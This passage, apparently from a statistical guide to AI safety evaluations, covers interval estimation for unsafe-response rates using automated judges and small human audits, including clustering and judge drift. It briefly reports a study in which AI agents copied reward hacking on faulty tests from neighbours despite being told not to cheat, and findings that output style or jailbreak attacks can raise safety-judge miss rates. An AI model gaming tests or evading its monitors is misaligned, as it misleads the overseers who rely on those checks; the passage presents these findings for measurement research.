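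Kluger and colleagues require the selection probabilities in a weighted audit to be known and to stay away from zero and one. The probabilities may depend on anything recorded for every transcript, such as the judge's label, but given that information, selection must not depend on the human label. An evaluator who picks out transcripts that look suspicious doesn't know these probabilities and so can't weight by their inverses. Kluger and colleagues also warn that their stratified bootstrap, which they tested with four age bands in census data, suits a small number of large strata. With 200 scenarios as strata and two or three audited transcripts in each, the bootstrap would understate the variance, as in Hesterberg's example of a survey with two subjects per stratum.

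### Judges tuned on the audit

All these schemes assume that the judge was fixed before anyone looked at the audit's labels. Suppose an evaluator reads the disagreements and rewrites the judge's prompt, and the new prompt removes five of the eight false alarms in the audit but changes nothing on other transcripts. The audit now has three false alarms and three misses, so the rectifier is zero and the corrected estimate rises from 3.4% to 4.4%. False alarms are as common as before in the judge-only set, but the audit now understates their rate.

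The interval also shrinks, because having six disagreements instead of 11 lowers the standard error from 0.69 to 0.53 points, although the judge is no better on new transcripts. Resampling cannot reveal the problem, because every resample is drawn from the same transcripts that shaped the prompt.

The simplest solution is to tune the judge on one part of the audit and calculate the rectifier from the rest. If the evaluator used 100 labels for tuning and 400 for the rectifier, the estimate would again be unbiased. But if the tuning did not improve the judge, the standard error would rise from 0.69 to 0.77 points, about the same as using all 500 human labels without a judge.

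Cross-fitting avoids this waste by using every label for both purposes, though never for both with the same version of the judge. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for predictors that analysts train on their own labelled data. Applied to the audit, it works as follows:

1. Divide the 500 audited transcripts at random into ten folds of 50.
2. For each fold, tune a judge on the other 450 transcripts and use it to label the 50 in the fold.
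3. Have all ten judges label the judge-only transcripts, and average their labels.
4. Add the average of human label minus judge label in the audit, where each transcript's judge label comes from the judge that was not tuned on it.

The estimate is unbiased because no fold was used to build the judge that grades it. The judge's two rates therefore cancel on average, as they do for a judge fixed in advance.

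Zrnic and Candès compared cross-fitting with simple splitting on several problems, including estimating the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015. They had satellite images of the whole forest and labels from field visits for a few parcels. With 319 to 957 labels, cross-fitting gave narrower 90% intervals than either splitting or the field labels alone, and their width varied less from one random split to another.

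For the bootstrap version, Zrnic applies the two-part scheme to the labels from steps 2 and 3 without retuning the judges in each resample. The intervals were very similar to those from the cross-fitting formula. Skipping the retuning is reasonable only if the ten judges behave alike. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) states this condition formally, requiring that the predictors from different folds become indistinguishable from their average as the number of labels grows. A prompt that changes greatly when 50 examples are left out would not satisfy this condition.

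Cross-fitting also needs a tuning procedure that the evaluator can repeat from scratch for each fold, such as an automatic search over prompts or a fixed rule for choosing examples. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns against tuning or preprocessing on the full set of labels before dividing them into folds. A person who has read all 500 transcripts cannot rewrite a prompt by hand without being influenced by the 50 in the held-out fold, so a hand-written prompt needs a separate set of labels that nobody consulted while writing it.

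## Small audits and rare unsafe behaviour

Three of the audit's 15 unsafe transcripts got past the judge, and those three carry the whole correction for misses. Each adds 0.2 points to the PPI estimate and stands for about 20 transcripts in the batch of 10,000. The chance that a resample of 500 leaves out all three is

(1 − 3/500)^500 = 4.9%

so the judge appears to miss nothing in about one resample in 20. For the share of all transcripts that are unsafe and missed, the percentile interval runs from 0% to 1.4%. The lower limit is impossible, since people have already found three such transcripts.

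The bootstrap interval is too low at both ends. The exact binomial method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, gives an interval of 0.1% to 1.7%. If the true miss rate were at the upper limit, an audit of 500 would contain three or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower limit, the audit would contain three or more only 2.5% of the time.

### An audit that contains no misses

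Suppose the audit had by chance included three safe transcripts instead of the three unsafe ones that the judge missed. If 0.6% of all transcripts are unsafe and missed by the judge, about 5% of audits of 500 transcripts and 55% of audits of 100 will contain no misses. In this example, the human auditors would find 12 unsafe transcripts, all flagged by the judge, so the judge's estimated sensitivity would be 100% in the audit and in every resample.

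An evaluator who combines the unsafe shares among flagged transcripts (12 of 20) and passed ones (none of 480) gets

(438 × 0.60 + 9,562 × 0) / 10,000 = 2.6%

with a bootstrap interval of about 1.6% to 3.6%. All of that width comes from the flagged transcripts. The bootstrap puts the number of unsafe transcripts among the 9,562 that the judge passed at exactly zero, with no uncertainty. Neither more resamples nor BCa can change that.

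A binomial bound does allow for misses that the audit failed to catch. If a share u of the passed transcripts is unsafe, the chance of finding none in 480 is (1 − u)^480. Setting this to 2.5% gives

u = 1 − 0.025^(1/480) = 0.77%

The batch could therefore contain up to 73 missed unsafe transcripts, which would add 0.7 points to the unsafe rate, slightly more than the 0.6 points added by the three misses in the original audit. The same calculation gives a lower limit of 74% for the sensitivity when 12 out of 12 unsafe transcripts are caught. Reducing the bound on u to 0.1% would require auditing almost 3,700 passed transcripts and finding them all safe.

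### The survey with two false positives

The Santa Clara antibody survey has the same form as a safety evaluation with an automated judge and a small human audit, with false positives as the rare event. The blood test was positive for 50 of 3,300 volunteers and two of 401 antibody-free samples. It detected 103 of 122 known infections, and the corrected infection rate was 1.2%.

DiCiccio and colleagues treated the estimated rates as the true ones, simulated 100,000 surveys of the same size and calculated several kinds of nominal 95% interval from each. The delta method, which uses a variance formula and the normal curve, covered the true infection rate in 90.4% of the surveys. The percentile and BCa intervals each covered it in 89.5%, so BCa's second-order accuracy did not improve coverage here. Coverage fell sharply when there were fewer known negatives or fewer positive results, and the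 intervals missed the true rate more often on one side than on the other.

Most of the failures occur in simulated surveys with no false positives. Two are expected, but about 13% of the surveys contain none. The estimated specificity is then 100% in every resample, so the correction subtracts nothing for false positives. In such a survey with the usual 50 positives, the estimate rises to 1.8% and the percentile interval runs from about 1.3% to 2.3%, which excludes the true 1.2%. The interval lies above the true rate in roughly two thirds of the surveys without a false positive, which accounts for most of the 10.5% of all surveys in which it fails.

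The example audit is safer in this respect because it contains eight false alarms, and almost every audit with the same judge would contain at least one. The problem would return with a better judge. A judge with a specificity of 99.6% would produce only about two false alarms on average among 485 safe transcripts.

In *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity and Sensitivity*, Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) ran similar simulations at different specificities, with 1,000 data sets per setting. At a true infection rate of 1.2% and with 371 known negatives, bootstrap coverage ranged from 89.8% to 96.2%. It was lowest at a specificity of 99.6%, where the test gives one or two false positives among the known negatives on average, and often none. Coverage recovered at perfect specificity because an estimate of no false positives was then correct.

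With 3,324 known negatives, coverage stayed between 93.6% and 96.4%. The extra samples also narrowed the interval for the real survey more than a better interval method could. The exact interval of Cai and colleagues ran from 0% to 2.1% with 371 known negatives and from 0.7% to 1.9% with 3,324. With the larger sample, the bootstrap gave almost the same interval.

They found much lower bootstrap coverage when the survey results were weighted: 80% to 94% with weights for six strata, and 50% to 86% with a separate weight for each person. Weighting can lower coverage because a few heavily weighted observations may dominate the estimate, as the transcripts missed by the judge do in an audit that oversamples flagged ones. But these figures are doubtful, because the weighted bootstrap intervals have almost the same average widths as the unweighted delta-method intervals, which suggests that the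 weights were left out when the widths were calculated.

### Bootstrap intervals below 100 items

Arawjo tested intervals for the small evaluations that many researchers run, with up to 100 items. For yes-or-no data, the simulations used 12 true rates from 2% to 98% and drew 2,000 data sets for each combination of rate and sample size. Averaged over the rates, nominal 95% intervals had this coverage:

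| Interval | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| BCa | 67.8% | 79.2% | 87.9% | 92.9% |
| Studentized | 59.8% | 74.0% | 77.2% | 87.5% |
| Smooth bootstrap | 72.2% | 83.6% | 89.8% | 94.2% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |

The Wilson interval, which is computed without resampling, contains every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error that the candidate rate implies. It therefore has positive width even when the audit finds no unsafe transcripts. On average, Wilson intervals were only 14% wider than percentile intervals. Clopper-Pearson intervals were 26% wider than percentile intervals, and their coverage was at least 95% in every setting.

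In the worst setting, all four bootstrap variants in the table had 16.6% coverage. That is close to the chance that a sample of ten items includes at least one case of an outcome whose true rate is 2%. If the sample includes none, the interval has no width.

The smooth bootstrap adds random noise to each resampled value, so resamples can include values not in the original sample. Arawjo describes it as the only variant that holds its nominal coverage on continuous scores and on ratings from 1 to 5, though its intervals become too wide as the sample grows. The detailed results support this for ratings, where coverage was 95% to 96%. For the average of continuous scores, coverage was only 88.8% with 15 items and 92.7% with 30. The smooth bootstrap still performed poorly on yes-or-no data, probably because the usual method scales the noise to the spread of the sample, which is zero when all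 the labels agree.

The bootstrap did better on samples from real benchmarks. The percentile interval covered the full benchmark's rate 85.5% of the time with 15 items and 95.3% with 100, perhaps because fewer of those rates were extreme. For the difference between two models on the same simulated yes-or-no items, however, no bootstrap variant reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. The percentile interval's coverage was 88.6%.

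Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. For rare behaviour, the number of unsafe transcripts is a better guide to whether to use the bootstrap than the number of items. Rates of 2% in 100 transcripts and 0.4% in 500 both give two unsafe transcripts on average, and about 13% of such audits contain none. For the related task of comparing several models with Romano-Wolf, a resampling method, Arawjo recommends a different method if any model has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome. The example audit has 15 unsafe transcripts but only three misses.

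Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and it applies the same minimum to the human labels used to correct a judge. This minimum is based loosely on the simulations, in which false positives were hardest to control at 15 without losing the power to detect real differences. It is also based on earlier work by Eyre and Madras, who found that PPI performs poorly with very few labels. Arawjo recommends 30 labels in practice.

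Audits of 15 or 30 transcripts are too small for rare unsafe behaviour. If the true rate is 3%, 63% of 15-transcript audits and 40% of 30-transcript audits contain no unsafe transcript, so they can't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity. Arawjo's tests of judge-corrected methods would not have revealed this problem, because their standard yes-or-no data had a true rate of one half.

### Testing every candidate rate

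The bootstrap simulates repeated studies from the rates observed in the data, including an observed error rate of zero. Test inversion simulates them from the rates that a candidate answer would require. DiCiccio and colleagues apply it to the survey as follows:

1. Choose a candidate value θ₀ for the true rate.
2. Among all combinations of positive rate, sensitivity and specificity that imply θ₀, find the one that fits the data best.
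3. Simulate many data sets of the original size from that combination, and calculate a test statistic in each, such as the corrected estimate.
4. Find the share of simulated statistics at least as high as the observed one, and the share at least as low.
5. Keep θ₀ if both shares are at least 2.5%. The interval consists of all the candidates that survive.

If nobody in the survey had been infected, all 52 positives among the volunteers and the known negatives would be false. The best-fitting false-positive rate would be 52 out of 3,701, or 1.4%, and we would expect between five and six false positives among the 401 known negatives. There were only two, but the chance of two or fewer is about 7%, so an infection rate of zero stays in the interval. The percentile and BCa intervals excluded zero, starting at 0.1%.

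This procedure had coverage between 94.6% and 96.5% with six different test statistics, and the average length of its intervals was within 2% of the delta method's. Coverage therefore improved because the limits were better placed rather than because the intervals were longer. The most reliable statistic was the signed square root of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much worse the model fits the data when the rate is fixed at θ₀. A normal or chi-squared approximation can replace the simulation in step 3. It is faster and gave coverage between 92.7% and 96.3%.

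For the example audit, a likelihood-ratio interval with the chi-squared approximation runs from 2.1% to 4.5%, and the PPI++ bootstrap interval runs from 2.1% to 4.4%. The choice of method therefore matters little with 15 unsafe transcripts and three misses.

Step 2 can go wrong because the best-fitting error rates are still estimates. To guarantee coverage, the analyst has to test each candidate θ₀ against every plausible set of error rates and keep it if any of them makes the data unsurprising. Cai and colleagues first calculate 99.9% intervals for the positive rate, sensitivity and specificity. They then lay a fine grid over the combinations within these intervals that imply θ₀, simulate at each grid point, and keep θ₀ if the largest p-value is at least 4.7%. The threshold is 0.3 percentage points below 5% to allow for the chance that one of the three intervals misses its true value.

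Computing one interval takes about half a minute on a desktop computer. Fixing the sensitivity at its estimate is faster, and coverage stayed at about 95% or higher in the simulations with an infection rate of 1.2% and 371 known negatives. Fixing the positive rate as well reduced coverage to 46% when the specificity was perfect.

The p-value could be higher between grid points than at them. DiCiccio and colleagues account for this by using the most unfavourable corner of each grid cell. They also test the two ends of the interval separately, so that neither misses the true rate more often than allowed. Their guaranteed version covered the true rate in at least 99.8% of simulated surveys, but its intervals were 40% to 53% longer than the delta method's.

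| Method in the antibody survey | 95% interval | Average length, delta method = 1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 0.3% to 2.2% | 1.00 | 90.4% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.1% to 2.1% | 1.01 | 89.5% |
| BCa bootstrap | 0.1% to 2.0% | 1.03 | 89.5% |
| Test inversion, signed likelihood ratio | 0.0% to 2.1% | 1.00 | 95.1% |
| Test inversion, guaranteed | 0.0% to 2.6% | 1.40 | 99.8% |
| Projection | 0.1% to 2.8% | 1.46 | 100.0% |

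### Projection

Projection, in the last row, is the easiest way to get a guarantee. The analyst calculates an exact interval for each of the three rates, then finds the lowest and highest corrected rates possible within those intervals. Each interval needs a confidence level of 98.3%, because 0.983³ is about 0.95. This needs no simulation because the corrected rate always rises with the positive rate and falls as the false-positive rate or the sensitivity rises. The resulting interval is too wide because it allows all three estimates to be badly wrong at once, with every error pushing the corrected rate the same way.

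In the example audit, the exact intervals are 3.9% to 4.9% for the judge's flag rate, 0.6% to 3.6% for its false-alarm rate and 46% to 97% for its sensitivity. Projecting them, by putting their extremes into the Rogan-Gladen formula, gives an unsafe rate between 0.3% and 9.5%. The audit's human labels alone, 15 unsafe out of 500, give an exact interval of 1.7% to 4.9%. An evaluator who has a random audit and wants guaranteed coverage would do much better to use the human labels alone than to project.

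### A closed-form interval

In 2014 Lang and Reiczigel published an interval for the Rogan-Gladen estimate that needs only a calculator. Lee and colleagues recommend it for evaluations with a judge. It adds a few imaginary observations to each count so that no estimated error rate can be exactly zero. For a 95% interval, the evaluator adds 1.92 flags and 1.92 passes to the judge-only transcripts, one correct and one incorrect judgement to the audit's safe transcripts, and one of each to its unsafe ones. In the example, the adjusted rates are

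flag rate: (418 + 1.92) / (9,500 + 3.84) = 4.42%

specificity: (477 + 1) / (485 + 2) = 98.15%

sensitivity: (12 + 1) / (15 + 2) = 76.5%

With these, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 3.44%, and the usual variance formula, with the adjusted rates and sample sizes, gives a standard error of 0.96 points. The method also moves the centre of the interval by

2 × 1.96² × [θ·q1(1 − q1)/17 − (1 − θ)·q0(1 − q0)/487] = 0.25 points

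where θ, q1 and q0 are the adjusted values. The interval is therefore

3.44% + 0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.96 points

or 1.8% to 5.6%. Without the adjustments it would be 1.8% to 5.3%.

The adjustments matter more when a count is zero. In the audit with no misses, the adjusted sensitivity is 13/14 instead of 100%, and the interval is 1.5% to 4.3% instead of 1.6% to 4.0%. For the antibody survey, the closed-form interval is 0.0% to 2.1%, the same as the test-inversion interval to one decimal place. If the survey had found no false positives among the known negatives, the closed-form interval would be 0.8% to 2.4%. This includes the true rate of 1.2%, which the percentile interval excludes.

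Lee and colleagues found coverage close to 95% in simulations with true rates from 0 to 1. But those simulations used judges with sensitivity and specificity of 70% or 90%, and the main ones had 100 human labels for each class, so they do not show how well the interval works with 15 unsafe transcripts and a specificity above 98%. One imaginary miss has little effect among 100 unsafe transcripts, but with 15 it lowers the estimated sensitivity by 3.5 points, and with three it would dominate the estimate.

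The interval is also imprecise because it is based on the Rogan-Gladen estimator. At 1.8% to 5.6%, it is wider than the exact interval from the 500 human labels alone. It is more useful when the labelled transcripts come from a separate collection with a different unsafe rate, as in the antibody survey. For a random audit with very few unsafe transcripts, a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval on the human labels seems safer, even though it doesn't use the judge's labels, which could add precision.

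## What it means for judge errors to be correlated

The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals still assume that the audited transcripts are independent. The judge's errors are correlated when knowing that it was wrong about one transcript changes the chance that it was wrong about another. A consistent blind spot, which makes the judge repeat the same mistake, is a bias and need not break the independence assumption, although evaluators sometimes think it must.

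Suppose the judge flags every safe transcript that contains a scene from a play, and such transcripts make up 1.6% of the total. In an audit of 500 independent transcripts, the number of false alarms would average eight, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A judge that raised false alarms at random, at the same rate, would produce the same average and standard deviation. The rectifier therefore works equally well for both judges, with the same standard error.

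### Why a fixed judge makes independent errors

Write dᵢ for the human label minus the judge label on transcript i, so that the rectifier is the average of dᵢ over the audit. The argument for the usual standard error has four premises:

1. The evaluator fixed the judge before anyone looked at the audit.
2. The judge's label for a transcript depends on that transcript alone, apart from any fresh randomness in the judge's output.
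3. The transcripts are independent draws from one population.
4. The audit and the judge-only transcripts are independent samples from that population.

The judge is fixed and grades each transcript separately, so dᵢ depends only on transcript i and its human label. If the transcripts are independent, the errors are too, and the variance of the rectifier is the variance of dᵢ divided by n. The rectifier also removes the judge's average error, however large, because both sets come from the same population.

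Broska and Howes (2026) point out in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* that grouped data violate the last two premises. Transcripts from one scenario resemble one another, and the same scenario can supply both audited and judge-only transcripts.

Suppose the transcripts contain scenes from plays because some scenarios ask for them, and each of those scenarios produces 50 false alarms. If 1.6% of possible scenarios do this, a set of 200 will contain about three on average, but some sets might contain none and others six. The share of false alarms among 10,000 transcripts then has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.13 if the transcripts were independent.

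This matters for a claim about new scenarios. For the unsafe rate in this batch, a random audit is enough even if the transcripts are dependent. In that case the second premise is unnecessary too, provided the rectifier uses the labels the judge gave in the actual run.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two transcripts of the same group. For a yes-or-no outcome such as the human label, it is

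ρ = (variance of the unsafe rate between scenarios) / [θ(1 − θ)]

ρ is 0 if every scenario has the same unsafe rate, and 1 if each scenario's transcripts are either all unsafe or all safe. If θ is 3% and ρ is 0.2, a transcript would have a 3% + 0.2 × 97%, or about 22%, chance of being unsafe when another transcript from the same scenario is unsafe.

To see the effect on an average, take n transcripts in groups of m, each with variance σ². Every transcript has a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m − 1 others in its group and none with the rest. Adding up the variances and covariances and dividing by n² gives

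variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective number of labels, which is the number of independent labels that would give an equally precise estimate. The table shows this calculation for 500 human labels with ρ = 0.2.

| How the evaluator spreads 500 labels | Design effect | Effective labels | Standard error for new scenarios |
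|---|---|---|---|
| Ten whole scenarios of 50 | 10.8 | 46 | 2.5 points |
| At random from all 10,000 transcripts | 1.5 | 336 | 0.93 points |
| Two or three from every scenario | 1.3 | 380 | 0.88 points |
| One from each of 500 scenarios | 1 | 500 | 0.76 points |

A random audit does slightly worse than an evenly spread one because it takes six or more transcripts from some scenarios and none from others. For groups of unequal size, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n, which is about 3.4 for a random audit.

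Labelling more transcripts from the same scenario soon adds little information. However many transcripts are labelled, one scenario is worth at most 1/ρ independent labels. That limit is five in this example, so ten scenarios are worth at most 50.

If the estimates were roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval that ignored the grouping would contain the true rate for new scenarios in about 89% of studies with a random audit, but in only 45% of studies that audited ten whole scenarios. Broska and Howes found a similarly large shortfall in data on politicians' appearances in television news, where ordinary 95% PPI++ intervals had less than 60% coverage.

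The intraclass correlation of the judge's errors may be higher or lower than that of the human labels. If it were also 0.2, auditing ten whole scenarios would raise the rectifier's standard error from 0.66 to 2.2 points.

ρ is hard to estimate from a small audit of rare behaviour. A random audit of 500 transcripts contains about 610 pairs from the same scenario. On average, both transcripts would be unsafe in about four of these pairs if ρ were 0.2, and in about 0.5 if ρ were zero. Using the judge's flags on all 10,000 transcripts gives 245,000 pairs, but the correlation between flags also reflects false alarms shared by transcripts from the same scenario.

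In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the design effect to safety benchmarks, which often contain many prompts written from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal size. Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into a binomial formula, because the design effect describes only the variance.

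The audit of ten whole scenarios shows how wrong this can be. With independent sampling, the chance of finding no unsafe transcripts among 500 is less than one in a million. With 46 effective labels, the chance is 24%. If the scenarios' unsafe rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for varying proportions, it is about 4%.

Even published results sometimes leave the unit of analysis unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The evaluators had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Treating prompts as the unit gives an exact confidence interval of 0.3% to 3.1%, but users receive individual responses, and the card does not report how many of those were harmful.

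Some data have almost no grouping. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts and hardly any prompts repeat. Allowing for correlation within prompts barely changed the standard errors. The same might be true of a month of logged conversations, unless a few users wrote many of them.

### Scenarios, attacks and writing styles

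Scenarios are the most obvious way to group transcripts in an evaluation, but a shared attack template or writing style can also link transcripts from different scenarios. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of a model's output could raise a safety judge's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points on the same data set. If an attack makes the model answer in a style that raises the miss rate, the judge will tend to miss that attack's successes in every scenario.

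*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a larger test of how judge accuracy varies. Its researchers used five attack methods on four open-weight models, with 100 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. An automated judge called StrongREJECT screened the outputs, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged. They considered only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The article attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.)

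The researchers then took 2,746 of these outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack, and gave them to four other judges. Average accuracy was 53% or 57%, depending on which part of the article one follows, where guessing would score 50%. It varied with the source of the output:

- **Model:** On plain requests without a disguise, HarmBench's own judge was right about 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. Outputs from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall.
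- **Attack:** For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability that a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful output above a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.
- **Category:** Accuracy also differed between kinds of harm, such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, and between individual requests.

These accuracies apply only to flagged outputs, which are harder to grade than most. The example judge is right about 97.8% of the audit but only 60% of the 20 transcripts it flagged, and an evaluator who labelled just those 20 would see only the 60% figure. Similarly, screening with StrongREJECT removed most of the plain refusals, which almost any judge would pass, and kept outputs that had already misled one judge. The results therefore show that judges are poor at separating difficult cases, but they do not measure a judge's accuracy or specificity across a whole evaluation.

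The screening also hides misses, since nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT did not flag. The researchers correct an attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flags that are right, which does not account for misses. In the running example, leaving out the misses would lower the estimate from 3.2% to 2.6%.

The figures suggest that errors are shared within a group, but they are not conclusive. The balanced set has about 137 outputs per combination of model and attack, so the difference between 45% and 58% is only about twice its standard error. The researchers also chose this difference from many comparisons as an illustration. If it is real, it corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.017 between errors. Even a correlation this small would produce a design effect of 2.7 in an audit of 500 outputs spread over five attacks, because each group would contain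 100 outputs.

### Batches graded in one context

Evaluators can save money by putting many transcripts into one prompt and asking the judge for a verdict on each. The label for a transcript may then depend on the others in the prompt. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small open-weight models grade 2,000 social-media comments for harm in batches of 25. Sorting the comments into different random batches changed 13% to 16% of the decisions. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction, altered at most 4% to 7%.

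A check of average accuracy would probably have missed this, because batching barely changed how well the models ranked items compared with human labels, either on the harm task or on a second task, grading pupils' short answers. Larger models were steadier, but new batches still changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. The effect was much smaller, at 3% to 4%, on the easy task of deciding whether a review was favourable.

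Xie and Alanwar traced the effect by editing the models' answers partway through. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%. This creates more correlation if the neighbours shift a batch's verdicts in the same direction. If one very harmful transcript makes all the others look mild, for example, the judge may miss several at once. If the judge grades the file in its original order, each batch would also contain only one scenario, so the effects of batch and scenario would be hard to separate.

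Batching causes a simpler problem when the judge grades the full set in batches but regrades the audited transcripts one at a time. In Xie and Alanwar's harm task, Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments when it graded them individually and 31% when it graded them in batches. Adding a rectifier computed from the individual grades to the batched flag rate would make the corrected rate 18 points too low. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items individually and storing the computation for the shared instructions so that the judge doesn't repeat it for each item.

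### A judge that changes during the run

If the provider of a hosted judge updates it halfway through an evaluation, the same change in the judge's standard affects every transcript graded afterwards. The direction of this change is hard to predict. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared successive versions of three open-weight judges on the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model was stricter on a specially constructed set, but the difference was small and uncertain on ordinary proposals. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific assessment of each.

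*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) likewise found no consistent direction across five updates to judges that scored essays. The tests used a hosted platform where the same model name can later refer to a different version, so an evaluator who records only the name may miss an update.

A random audit that uses the judge's original labels from the run still corrects the average error, because it includes labels from both versions in about the same proportions as the full run. The correction fails if the old version graded the audit and the new one graded everything else. Suppose the update doubles the example judge's false-alarm rate, from 1.65% of safe transcripts to 3.3%. The judge would flag another 1.6% of all transcripts, but the rectifier would not change, so the PPI estimate would be 1.6 points too high on average.

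### Agents that influence one another

Even with a perfect judge, transcripts can depend on one another if the models under test see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built 12 networks of 256 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and were told not to cheat. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. In every network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code.

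Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. None of the 3,055 agents on a second problem cheated, so some of the similarity within a network may come from the task rather than from imitation.

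Vaid counts 9,167 agents in this experiment, but that figure counts each agent once per round, and the observations all come from the same 12 networks, about 764 per network. An intraclass correlation of 0.05 would reduce the total to about 230 effective observations, and adding rounds or agents to the same networks could not raise it above 240. An evaluator who wanted to estimate the cheating rate for such networks in general would need more networks.

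### Several judges on one transcript

Researchers also speak of correlated errors when several judges make the same mistake about one transcript. This is a different correlation, with different consequences. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families how pairs of sentences related logically, for example whether one implied the other. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the same formula, with judges in place of transcripts, gives

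9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 effective votes

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation with independent votes, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

Judging sentence pairs is unlike judging safety transcripts, but judges' errors were also correlated in a study that used safety data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of responses from a safety data set. The errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.60, which makes their three votes equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. On a general benchmark, where each was right more than 90% of the time, the correlation was 0.56. Ten open-weight judges, made from five models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

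Judges can make correlated errors even when the errors are independent across transcripts. Two identical copies of a judge always make the same errors, but if the transcripts are independent, so are each copy's errors on them. An evaluator can treat a panel's majority vote as a single fixed judge, and a random audit will correct its average error in the usual way. The correlation only means that the panel improves accuracy less than the same number of judges with independent errors would.

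The interval becomes too narrow if the evaluator counts every vote as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated sets of 100 response pairs, with one vote from each of the ten open-weight judges on every pair. A test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the sets, while a test with one observation per pair did so in 52%. Resampling individual votes would make the same mistake as resampling the file in which a faulty script copied every transcript 50 times.

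## Resampling whole groups of transcripts

Transcripts from one scenario may depend on one another, but scenarios drawn independently do not. The group bootstrap, which statisticians call the cluster bootstrap, therefore draws scenarios instead of transcripts. For the corrected unsafe rate in the example, the steps are:

1. Sort the file by scenario, so that each of the 200 scenarios holds its 50 judge labels and the human labels of any transcripts in the audit.
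2. Draw 200 scenarios with replacement and keep every transcript and label in them. A scenario that comes up twice enters the resample twice.
3. Calculate the human rate and the judge's rate among the resampled audited transcripts, and the judge's rate among the resampled judge-only ones.
4. Combine the three rates into the corrected rate, recomputing the PPI++ weight if the estimate uses one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

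Efron's justification for resampling independent observations also applies to resampling whole scenarios. Each scenario supplies a few totals, such as its numbers of audited transcripts, unsafe transcripts and flags. The corrected rate is a smooth function of the averages of these totals over 200 independent scenarios. The method doesn't need a model of how transcripts within a scenario depend on one another, but it resamples only 200 scenarios rather than 10,000 transcripts.

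If the intraclass correlation of the human labels is 0.2, the standard error of PPI++ for new scenarios is 0.78 percentage points, compared with 0.57 if the transcripts were independent. The usual 95% interval widens from 2.1%–4.3% to 1.7%–4.8%. An evaluator who resampled transcripts one at a time would get the narrower interval, which would contain the true rate for new scenarios in only about 85% of studies.

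*A Proportional Random Effect Block Bootstrap for General Clustered Data* (Tho, Chambers and Welsh, 2025) mentions an optional second stage, resampling the observations within each group drawn. For the audit, this would count the chance variation within scenarios twice, because the differences between the observed scenario averages already include it. The standard error of the human rate alone would rise from 0.93 to about 1.08 points. The paper's own method fits a regression model and resamples group effects and residuals separately. It can handle groups of very different sizes but suits continuous measurements better than rare yes-or-no labels.

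### Why both sets need the same scenarios

The two-part bootstrap draws the audited and judge-only transcripts separately, as if the two sets shared no scenarios. But in the example, about 185 of the 200 scenarios have transcripts in both.

Suppose one scenario asks for a scene in a play, and the judge wrongly flags all 50 of its transcripts. Three of them are in the audit and the other 47 are in the judge-only set. If a group resample draws this scenario three times, the two extra copies raise the judge's rate by about 1.0 point in the judge-only set and 1.2 points in the audit. The human rate does not change. PPI subtracts one judge rate from the other, so most of the increase cancels, as it would in a real study that happened to include more scenarios of this kind. If the two sets were resampled separately, the judge-only rate could rise by a point without a matching change in the rectifier,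 and the interval would be too wide.

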